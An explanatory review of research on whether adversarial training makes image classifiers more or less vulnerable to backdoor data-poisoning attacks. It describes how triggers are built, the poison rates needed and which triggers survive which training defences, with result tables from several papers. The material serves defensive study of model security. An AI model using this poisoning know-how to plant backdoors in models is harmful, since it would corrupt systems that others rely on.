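# How Adversarial Training Affects Vulnerability to Backdoor Attacks

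## What are adversarial training and backdoor attacks?

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model so that small changes to an input do not change the model's prediction. It was developed as a defence against people who manipulate the inputs of a finished model. A backdoor attack tampers with a model during training so that a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, later controls the model's prediction. Attackers often do this by slipping altered examples into the training data. The two interact when someone runs adversarial training on data that an attacker has already poisoned.

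Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small colour training photographs in each of ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples for deep networks. They took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that gave $f(x+r)=l$. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

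Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In the same work, noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes many times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. The damage depends on the direction of the change, and an attacker can compute a harmful direction from the network itself. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the same definition, describing a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$ that lies a very small distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$ from a real input $x$ but makes the network give the wrong output.

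### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious remedy is to train on such examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate them and used it to lower a network's error on handwritten digits. The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

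$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $(x_i,y_i)$ for the $i$-th training image and its label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the changes $\delta$ that the training allows. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most on each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the loss is low in this worst case. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only "no change", the formula reduces to ordinary training.

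Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start from the training image plus a random change inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
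3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any value has strayed further from the original than the set allows, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

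The training algorithm then updates the weights using the final image and the dataset's label for the original. The next time the same image comes up, the search starts from scratch, because updating the weights alters which change to the image is worst.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, and ran seven steps of size 2. Papers usually write this budget as 8/255, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values slightly.

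Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 45.8% of images perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack. Training also takes several times more computation, since each of the seven attack steps used in training needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

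A limit on the change to each pixel value, called an $L_\infty$ bound, is only one possible perturbation set. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares four: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, spatial and perceptual. Its $L_\infty$ bounds range from 4/255 to 16/255. $L_2$ bounds limit the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so a few pixels can change a lot if the others stay the same. Spatial perturbations move pixels without changing their colours. Perceptual perturbations are limited by how much they change a network's internal activations, which serve as a stand-in for human vision. A low worst-case loss means that changes inside the chosen set will rarely fool the network, but it does not guarantee anything about changes outside the set.

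### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to deep learning with a road-sign detector. The backdoored network misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image contained a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a user who tested it only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor.

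In that scenario the attacker ran the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu et al., 2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with access only to the training data. The attack on a face-recognition model required no knowledge of its architecture or the rest of its training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. This weaker attacker is the relevant one here because a victim who runs adversarial training controls the training process.

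Suppose the attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to see birds on command. He takes a photograph of a truck and overwrites a 3 × 3 square in one corner with a small checkerboard. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the new image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where $t$ is the trigger pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ equals 1 in the corner square and 0 everywhere else. He changes the label from "truck" to "bird", does the same with some other photographs, and puts them all into a dataset that the victim later downloads.

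The victim trains as usual. Thousands of correctly labelled pictures teach the network to associate wheels and a cargo bed with "truck", so those features don't predict the "bird" label on the poisoned picture. The checkerboard is the one thing the mislabelled pictures have in common, and the network can lower its loss on all of them by associating it with "bird". After training, the network correctly classifies a photograph of a ship it has never seen, but returns "bird" if the attacker stamps the checkerboard on it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the original attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for it to work.

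Data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves, can also be used for purposes other than planting a backdoor. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one or a few specific test images. The attacker chooses these images in advance and does not alter them at test time, so there is no trigger. In availability poisoning, also called a delusive attack, the attacker aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Measuring accuracy on clean images reveals this damage but does not reveal a backdoor. Results on one kind of poisoning do not automatically apply to another.

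### The attacks used in later experiments

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks along several axes, two of which matter most for adversarial training. One is the shape of the trigger. A patch trigger changes a few pixels strongly, while a whole-image trigger changes the entire image faintly, by blending or warping. The other is whether the poisoned images are mislabeled. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker relabels them as the target class, as with the truck above. In a clean-label attack, they keep their correct labels, so a person looking through the dataset would see pictures of birds labeled "bird".

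BadNets is the attack just described: a fixed patch plus a false label. Some experiments also run a clean-label version, in which the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class. The Trojan attack, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, starts from a finished network. The attacker inverts the network to compute a trigger and then retrains it to respond to that trigger. (Many authors also use "trojan" as a synonym for any backdoor.)

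Turner and colleagues designed the label-consistent attack, which later papers abbreviate as LC or CLB, to make a network learn the patch even when every image is correctly labelled. A network can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its beak and feathers, so it has little need to learn the patch. Stamping the patch on a quarter of the target class's training images redirected more than half of the test images to that class for only one class in ten. Turner and colleagues therefore first used a separate network to add an adversarial perturbation to each image, which makes the bird hard for a network to recognise, although a person still can. The network being trained then relies on the patch. With 75 such images, the attack redirected more than half of the test images for half of the classes. For pipelines that crop and flip images during training, they repeated the patch in all four corners.

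Blended, one of the attacks of Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture into the whole image:

$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\, x$$

The pattern $t$ can be a cartoon (such as Hello Kitty) or random noise, and a small $\alpha$ keeps it faint. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed warping field instead of adding a pattern. People asked to tell warped images from clean ones got 28% of them wrong. Networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself, so Nguyen and Tran also trained them on images with other, random warps and correct labels. This step assumes that the attacker controls the training.

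The last two attacks give every image its own trigger, which defeats defences that search for one shared pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li et al., 2020) introduces SSBA, which uses an encoder network to hide a short text string in each image as invisible noise. The attacker only has to poison data. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces the input-aware attack (IAB), which trains a generator alongside the classifier. A trigger made for one image does not work on another. A mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, which makes IAB more like the patch attacks than the blended ones.

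| Attack | Trigger | Labels | What the attacker controls in the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Dirty; clean in some tests | Data and training |
| Trojan | Patch computed from the network | Dirty | A finished model and its retraining |
| Label-consistent (LC, CLB) | Patch | Clean | Data |
| Blended | Whole image | Dirty | Data |
| WaNet | Whole image (warp) | Dirty | Data and training |
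| SSBA | Whole image, different for each input | Dirty | Data |
| Input-aware (IAB) | Masked pattern, different for each input | Dirty | Data and training |

### How researchers measure the effects

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarially perturbed ones. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues count only images from other classes:

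$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $T$ applies the trigger. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues has no such condition. On CIFAR-10 the difference is worth about ten percentage points at the bottom of the scale, because a perfect model without any backdoor still assigns the real birds to "bird". A low figure therefore needs a look at how the experimenters counted.

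The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has tampered with. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) report that a low rate is stealthier but makes the backdoor harder to embed, while a high rate strengthens the backdoor but may harm the model's performance on clean inputs. A clean-label attack poisons only the target class, so the poison rate can obscure how much of that class has been altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each class, so a 5% poison rate alters half of the target class and a 10% rate alters all of it. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire target class, the network came to rely entirely on the trigger and misclassified every image of that class that lacked it.

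A dirty-label attacker who relabels 2,500 images from the other nine classes as "bird" leaves the 5,000 real bird images unchanged. One in three images labeled "bird" is then mislabeled, but the network still has plenty of correctly labeled birds to learn from. Two experiments with the same poison rate can leave the network with quite different numbers of clean examples in the target class.

Experiments on whether adversarial training helps against backdoors have had mixed results. It might be expected to help because a trigger is a small change to an image, and a network that has learned to ignore small changes should ignore triggers too. Gao and colleagues report this as the general belief, and some of their own experiments supported it. Other experiments found the opposite, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up a series of them by observing that models made robust to certain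 adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

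## How was it found that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant?

Researchers showed that adversarially trained networks can contain backdoors before anyone compared adversarial with ordinary training. In *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and colleagues (2020) stamped small squares on 1% of the training images in three datasets, relabelled those images as one target class, and ran adversarial training on the modified datasets. On average, the trained networks assigned 96.4% of test images with the squares to the target class. We can't tell from this figure whether adversarial training helped or hindered the attacker, because they did not also train the same networks in the ordinary way on the same poisoned data.

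Later in 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu compared ordinary and adversarial training in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They trained two networks of the same architecture on poisoned data, one with each method, and then tried the trigger on both. The trigger worked more often on the adversarially trained network for all three datasets.

### The experiment

Weng and colleagues used MNIST (60,000 small greyscale training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). They used a simple convolutional network for MNIST, a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, and a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers.

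The main experiments limited perturbations by their $L_\infty$ norm. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.3, with ten PGD steps of size 0.05. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the limit was 8/255, with five steps of size 2/255.

Weng and colleagues used a clean-label attack whose trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner of the image. The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 pixels on ImageNet, or roughly 1% of the image in each case. They report a poison rate of 5% of the training set, which is half of the target class on CIFAR-10.

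The researchers deliberately chose a weak attack, with a plain sticker as the trigger, so that they could isolate the effect of adversarial training. Earlier clean-label attacks used a second network to make the trigger easier to learn. Turner and colleagues, for example, used one to generate adversarial perturbations. If the victim runs adversarial training on images that already contain such perturbations, it is hard to tell whether the perturbations or the training changed the attack's success.

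A weak attack also leaves room for the success rate to rise. When Weng and colleagues relabelled the stickered images, as in a standard dirty-label attack, the backdoor already worked on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.1% of ImageNet images after ordinary training, so there was little or no room to see an increase.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
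| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The change is largest on ImageNet, where the sticker had almost no effect on the ordinary network but made the adversarially trained one assign about two-thirds of images to the target class. The success rates do not count images that really belong to the target class as successes.

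Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST, 10.7 on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on ImageNet. Accuracy on the target class may also have suffered more than the average shows. In a supplement to the paper, Weng and colleagues report that the adversarially trained ImageNet network recognised only 38% of clean images from the target class, against 55.5% across all classes. They do not give the figure for a network trained without poison, and some ImageNet classes are harder than others, so the sticker may not account for the whole gap.

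### Smaller, rarer and less regular triggers

Weng and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice in several ways. They shrank the sticker (down to a single pixel on MNIST and CIFAR-10), poisoned fewer images, and put the sticker in a random corner of each training image instead of always the same one. They also replaced the sticker with a watermark, or with a "channel" trigger that sets the blue values in a small region to zero. The channel trigger does not apply to MNIST, whose images have no colour. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after ordinary training, followed by the rate after adversarial training.

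| Version of the attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sticker, 5% poison rate | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| 2 × 2 sticker (14 × 14 on ImageNet) | 15.0% → 62.5% | 47.1% → 99.9% | 3.2% → 49.6% |
| 1 × 1 sticker (7 × 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| 2.5% poison rate | 11.4% → 58.0% | 30.8% → 95.4% | 1.6% → 46.6% |
| 1% poison rate | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
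| Random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero | – | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

The backdoor's success rate is higher after adversarial training in all 23 comparisons. The CIFAR-10 results at lower poison rates matter most in practice. At a poison rate of 1%, the attacker alters 500 images, a tenth of the target class. The backdoor then works about one time in seven after ordinary training and almost nine times in ten after adversarial training.

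The CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary training also agree with Turner and colleagues' results for a plain clean-label patch. With a quarter of the class poisoned (the 2.5% row), the model classifies only 30.8% of triggered images as the target class.

On ImageNet, adversarial training made some of the stealthier versions of the attack many times more effective, but they remained unreliable. The smallest sticker, the lowest poison rate and the channel trigger each still succeeded on about a fifth of images or fewer.

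The tables give one figure for each setting and don't report variation across repeated runs. This omission matters little for gaps of 40 or 50 points that recur across datasets, but it matters more for the watermark on CIFAR-10, where the rise was under seven points and the attack already worked well on the ordinary network.

### Other budgets, norms and networks

Weng and colleagues varied the PGD settings in the supplement, in case the effect depended on the ones they had first chosen. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 100% both when they doubled the number of steps to ten and when they also doubled the budget to 16/255. On ImageNet, the same changes gave 72.1% and 70.2%. On MNIST, halving the budget to 0.15 gave 37.7%, between the rates for ordinary training and for the full budget. Keeping the full budget but doubling the steps to 20 gave 57.7%, compared with 67.2% under the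 original settings.

Weng and colleagues warn against treating these rows as ordered by robustness, because a larger budget or more steps does not always make a network more robust. They compare each row only with ordinary training.

Replacing PGD with the fast one-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced a smaller rise, from 17.2% to 44.7% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 18.8% on ImageNet. It also reduced clean accuracy less. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 55.5% with PGD.

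With an $L_2$ perturbation set instead of $L_\infty$, the sticker still worked on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, but its success rate on ImageNet fell from 65.4% to 54.1%. The effect also persisted when every layer had twice as many filters, which gives a network more capacity to learn. In these wider networks, adversarial training raised the success rate from 52.6% to 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.8% to 68.5% on ImageNet.

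### Other defences against adversarial examples

Weng and colleagues tested two further defences, alone and combined with adversarial training. Lipschitz regularisation penalises a network whose output changes quickly as the input changes. Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the network's internal activations. Neither gave any real robustness on its own. Each cell below again shows the result for the defence with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

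| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz regularisation | 5.7% → 52.1% | 75.6% → 99.5% | Not run (too much memory) |
| Feature denoising | 9.6% → 20.8% | 99.6% → 100% | 6.9% → 68.0% |

Adding adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate every time, but two of these results complicate the idea of a trade-off between robustness and backdoor resistance. On MNIST, a simple task, the network with denoising layers reached 90.6% robust accuracy and was still fairly hard to backdoor, with only 20.8% of triggered images classified as the target class. On CIFAR-10, the network with denoising layers but no adversarial training was very easy to backdoor, with the sticker working on 99.6% of images, even though its robust accuracy was zero.

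PGD searches for harmful changes to an image but may miss some, so Weng and colleagues also tried interval bound propagation (IBP), a training method that can prove an image has none. IBP takes the range of values each pixel may have and computes, layer by layer, the resulting limits on the network's outputs. Training then lowers the loss for the worst output within those limits. If even that output gives the right label, no change within the perturbation set can alter the prediction, and the image counts as certified.

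On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, IBP certified 84.1% of test images but raised the sticker's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the sticker already worked on 99.9% of images after ordinary training of the network that Weng and colleagues used for IBP, so they cut the poison rate to 0.5%, or 250 images, to make a difference visible. At that rate, IBP raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100%. Few people would deploy the resulting network, because clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8% and IBP certified 25.8% of images.

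A certified network can still have a backdoor, because the certificate covers only pixel changes within the budget, and a sticker that overwrites pixels can change them by far more. The certificate also applies to the finished network, regardless of what it learned from its training data.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its three reviews. All three reviewers found the idea interesting, but they questioned several parts of the design.

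One reviewer called the main setting "not very realistic" because the attacker has to alter half of a CIFAR-10 class. The paper answers this objection fairly well by showing that the effect persists when the attacker alters only a tenth of the class, or a twentieth in the IBP experiment.

Poisoning half a class is also less unusual in this literature than it sounds. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still uses that proportion for two clean-label attacks, because they succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time when a tenth of the class carried the trigger. Other clean-label attacks now need far fewer poisoned images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a faint pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels to the whole image. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and changes of at most 10/255, its attack succeeds 95.72% of the time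 and does not require the victim to use adversarial training.

The same reviewer asked how the 5% carries over to ImageNet. The figure does not work as a share of the whole dataset, because one class out of 1,000 holds about 0.1% of the images, and 5% would be about fifty times the size of the target class. Neither the paper nor the supplement explains this. Weng and colleagues told the reviewers that half of an ImageNet class corresponds to 0.05% of the training data. The paper's ImageNet rates therefore make sense only if they are scaled to match CIFAR-10, so that 5% means half of the target class, 2.5% a quarter and 1% a tenth. On that reading, the main ImageNet attack altered roughly 650 photographs.

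Another reviewer thought that five to ten PGD steps were too few to measure robustness, and recommended about 200 steps with several random starts. A weak test attack makes a network look more robust than it is. The supplement includes results for at most 20 steps, and only on MNIST, but Weng and colleagues ran 200 steps for the reviewers. Robust accuracy fell from 93% to 92% on MNIST and from 45% to 39% on CIFAR-10, so the networks were less robust than reported but still far more robust than ordinary ones. The objection does not affect the attack success rates, because measuring them requires only the fixed trigger.

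That reviewer also asked for a curve showing how the backdoor's success changes as robustness increases. The paper mostly compares networks with almost no robustness to networks with a good deal of it. The half-budget MNIST run in the supplement is one intermediate point, and the one-step training arguably supplies a few more. Weng and colleagues responded by training CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, but the sticker worked on more than 99% of images at every budget, and the reviewer noted that this still did not show the transition.

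In another experiment, run for a reviewer, Weng and colleagues penalised the network for large input gradients, which mean that small changes to the pixels change its loss a lot. As they strengthened the penalty, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 0.7%, 2.5% and 13.2%, while the backdoor attack's success rate rose from 45.3% to 80.2%, 88.9% and 99.3%. Most of that increase came by the time robust accuracy reached 2.5%, which is too low to be useful. If this holds more widely, a defender could not avoid the problem by training for a little less robustness.

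The reviewers also asked about TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. When Weng and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, the backdoor attack's success rate rose from 27.5% to 98.8%.

In the experiments, the sticker worked better with adversarial training than without any defence. A reviewer objected to the threat model, considering it obvious that a defence designed for one attack need not stop another. That is true, but it does not imply that the defence would make the other attack more effective.

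After reading the authors' response, one reviewer wrote that the trade-off was clearly real but lowered their score to a weak accept, and another raised theirs to a weak reject. Both wanted a better explanation of the cause. Weng and colleagues had suggested that robust networks learn the trigger because it is a robust feature, but the remaining reviewer thought there was too little evidence for this. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the phenomenon interesting but doubted that "trade-off" was the best description, and suggested the narrower claim that robust networks tend to learn triggers that appear on correctly labelled images.

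Weng and colleagues' data fit a claim about clean-label attacks better than one about backdoors in general, because every attack they report against an adversarially trained network left the labels correct. They used stickers, watermarks and colour changes as triggers, on three image datasets, with $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ perturbation sets. The increase in vulnerability is well established for those triggers and budgets. Later summaries are often broader. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* cites their paper alongside four others for its general observation about robust models and backdoors, without limiting it to clean-label triggers.

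### Do mislabelled triggers behave the same way?

One reviewer asked whether a dirty-label attack does better or worse under robust training. The paper and its supplement contain no such test. Weng and colleagues told the reviewers that the success rates were similar under robust and standard training.

*Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) expanded the earlier work on backdoors in robust models by adding the ordinary networks that had been missing. It compared four dirty-label triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, using an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for adversarial training. The average success rate was 75.9% after ordinary training and 67.8% after adversarial training, so here the robust networks were slightly harder to backdoor.

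Results varied widely around this average, depending on the trigger. Two small squares in opposite corners worked on nearly every image with either standard or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the success rate of a single square from 99.1% to 82.6%. It reduced that of a faint fixed pattern over the whole image, for which Soremekun and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training set, from 99.0% to 21.1%. About ten points of that 21.1% don't indicate a backdoor, because they also counted images that really belonged to the target class.

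Soremekun and colleagues' results include an exception to their claim that the advantage of robust networks holds across attack types. On MNIST, the success rate of an invisible trigger they built from adversarial perturbations rose from 25.3% in standard networks to 59.9% in robust ones, and its average over the three datasets was slightly higher for the robust networks.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a more recent backdoor attack called Grond, whose trigger is a special type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training greatly increased robust accuracy in three CIFAR-10 architectures but did not reduce Grond's success rate in any of them. This result is weaker than Weng and colleagues', because an attack can survive a defence without benefiting from it.

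The sharpest contrast comes from MNIST, where PGD training had raised the sticker's success rate by 50 points. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) tested an X-shaped trigger on the same digits, with 0 as the target. The backdoor worked every time after ordinary training, even at a poison rate of 5%, but on at most 5% of images after PGD training, at any poison rate tested. The PGD-trained network also got a larger share of its training images wrong as the poison rate grew, as expected if it was not learning the poisoned images.

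## Which triggers does adversarial training suppress, and which does it leave in place?

The experiments that found opposite effects differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Weng and colleagues put stickers on correctly labelled images, while the researchers who found weaker backdoors after adversarial training used false labels, other patterns and sometimes another perturbation set. In a 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues compared perturbation sets and budgets directly. They made four poisoned versions of one dataset, each with a different attack, and ran adversarial training on each version with four perturbation sets. Their longer 2023 journal version covers more triggers and datasets.

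Whether adversarial training suppressed a trigger depended mainly on the type of perturbation used in training and the type of trigger. Training against small changes in pixel values removed faint triggers spread over the whole image but usually left patches in place. Training against small shifts in pixel positions removed patches but left blended patterns largely intact.

### Four perturbation sets against four attacks

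Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with the usual random cropping and flipping. The target class was "bird". They poisoned 0.5% of the training set for each of the two patch attacks, BadNets with a 3 × 3 checkerboard and the label-consistent attack. Both attacks kept the labels correct, so all 250 altered pictures came from the 5,000 pictures of birds. For Blended, with a Hello Kitty picture as the pattern, and for WaNet, they poisoned 5% of the training set and changed the labels of the poisoned pictures.

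The $L_\infty$ budgets ranged from 4/255 to 16/255, the $L_2$ budgets from 64/255 to 512/255, and the perceptual budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. Spatial training uses the same kind of gradient search as PGD to decide where to move the pixels. Its budget, which ranged from 0.025 to 0.1, limits how far the transformation's parameters may differ from those of the identity transformation.

With $L_\infty$ training, both patch attacks became more effective as the budget grew up to 12/255, a range that includes the usual budget of 8/255. At 12/255, the checkerboard worked on every test image, but clean accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 95% after ordinary training. At 16/255, the checkerboard's success rate fell almost to zero and clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

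Spatial training suppressed the same checkerboard trigger with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. At the smallest budget, the trigger worked on 3.03% of images and clean accuracy was 84.21%.

Blended behaved in the opposite way. $L_\infty$ training at 4/255 reduced its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with clean accuracy of 87.17%. $L_2$ training at 128/255 also brought the success rate close to zero. This agrees with the experiments of Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, in which adversarial training with almost the same $L_2$ budget weakened a faint whole-image pattern. Spatial training only lowered Blended's success rate to about 80%, and raising the spatial budget to 0.1 did not remove the backdoor.

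WaNet failed against every perturbation set. This is unsurprising for spatial training, because WaNet's trigger is itself a slight warp of the image. Gao and colleagues drew the lesson for attack designers that a trigger human inspectors rarely notice may still be fragile in training.

In the table, "stays" means that the backdoor still worked on most triggered images, and a dash means that Gao and colleagues give no separate result for that combination. The sinusoidal trigger comes from the journal version, which left out perceptual training.

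| Trigger | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Spatial | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | Stays up to 12/255, near zero at 16/255 | Stays | Near zero at 0.025 | Stays |
| Label-consistent (patch) | Stays up to 12/255, then falls | Stays | Removed | Stays |
| Blended (whole image) | Below 5% at 4/255 | Near zero at 128/255 | Stays, about 80% | Removed |
| Sinusoidal (whole image) | Near zero at 12/255 | – | Stays | – |
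| WaNet (whole image, warp) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Adversarial training can suppress a trigger that falls outside the perturbation set, as the Blended result shows. At an opacity of 0.1, blending in a second picture can change a pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255, yet training with a budget of 4 was enough to suppress the trigger. The change was up to six times larger than any adversarial perturbation used in training.

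### Stronger patterns, larger patches and false labels

In the journal version, Gao and colleagues tested how much these results depended on the particular triggers. They varied the opacity of the Hello Kitty picture from 0.05 to 0.2 and used adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The training almost removed the backdoor at opacities up to 0.15. At 0.2, the attack's success rate fell sharply, but some of the backdoor remained.

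The sinusoidal trigger (SIN) adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. $L_\infty$ training removed it too, but only at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 78%. That is three times the 4/255 budget that was enough for Blended. $L_\infty$ training therefore tends to remove whole-image triggers, but a budget that removes one may not remove another.

Among patch triggers, spatial training also worked against the Trojan attack and checkerboards from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels. Spatial budgets of 0.025 or 0.05 were enough when the stamped images kept their correct labels, but the defender needed 0.075 when the attacker gave them false labels, and even that failed at a poison rate of 10%. Gao and colleagues answer that few attackers can alter a tenth of a training set, and they cite an attack that succeeded with 0.01%. This is a fair point about realistic threats, but many papers on backdoor defences,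 including some discussed below, use 10% as their standard setting.

The same difference between patches and whole-image triggers appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, and on ten classes from ImageNet. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues had to use false labels because the clean-label patch worked less than 20% of the time.

### The usual budget against seven attacks

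*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) tested standard adversarial training against a wider range of attacks, as a baseline for the paper's own defence. The training used an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 with ten PGD steps of size 2/255. The networks were ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), and ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes).

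The poison rate was 10% for every attack except the label-consistent one, which can only alter images in the target class. That attack poisoned half of the class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rate after adversarial training.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
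| Trojan | Patch | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Label-consistent | Patch | 99.97% | 69.6% | 97.7% |
| Input-aware | Masked pattern, different for each input | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Blended | Whole image | 3.4% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| SSBA | Whole image, different for each input | 7.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| WaNet | Whole image (warp) | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

Every attack worked either nearly all the time or hardly at all, except the label-consistent attack on traffic signs, which fell in between. Among the whole-image attacks, only Blended on traffic signs worked more than 10% of the time.

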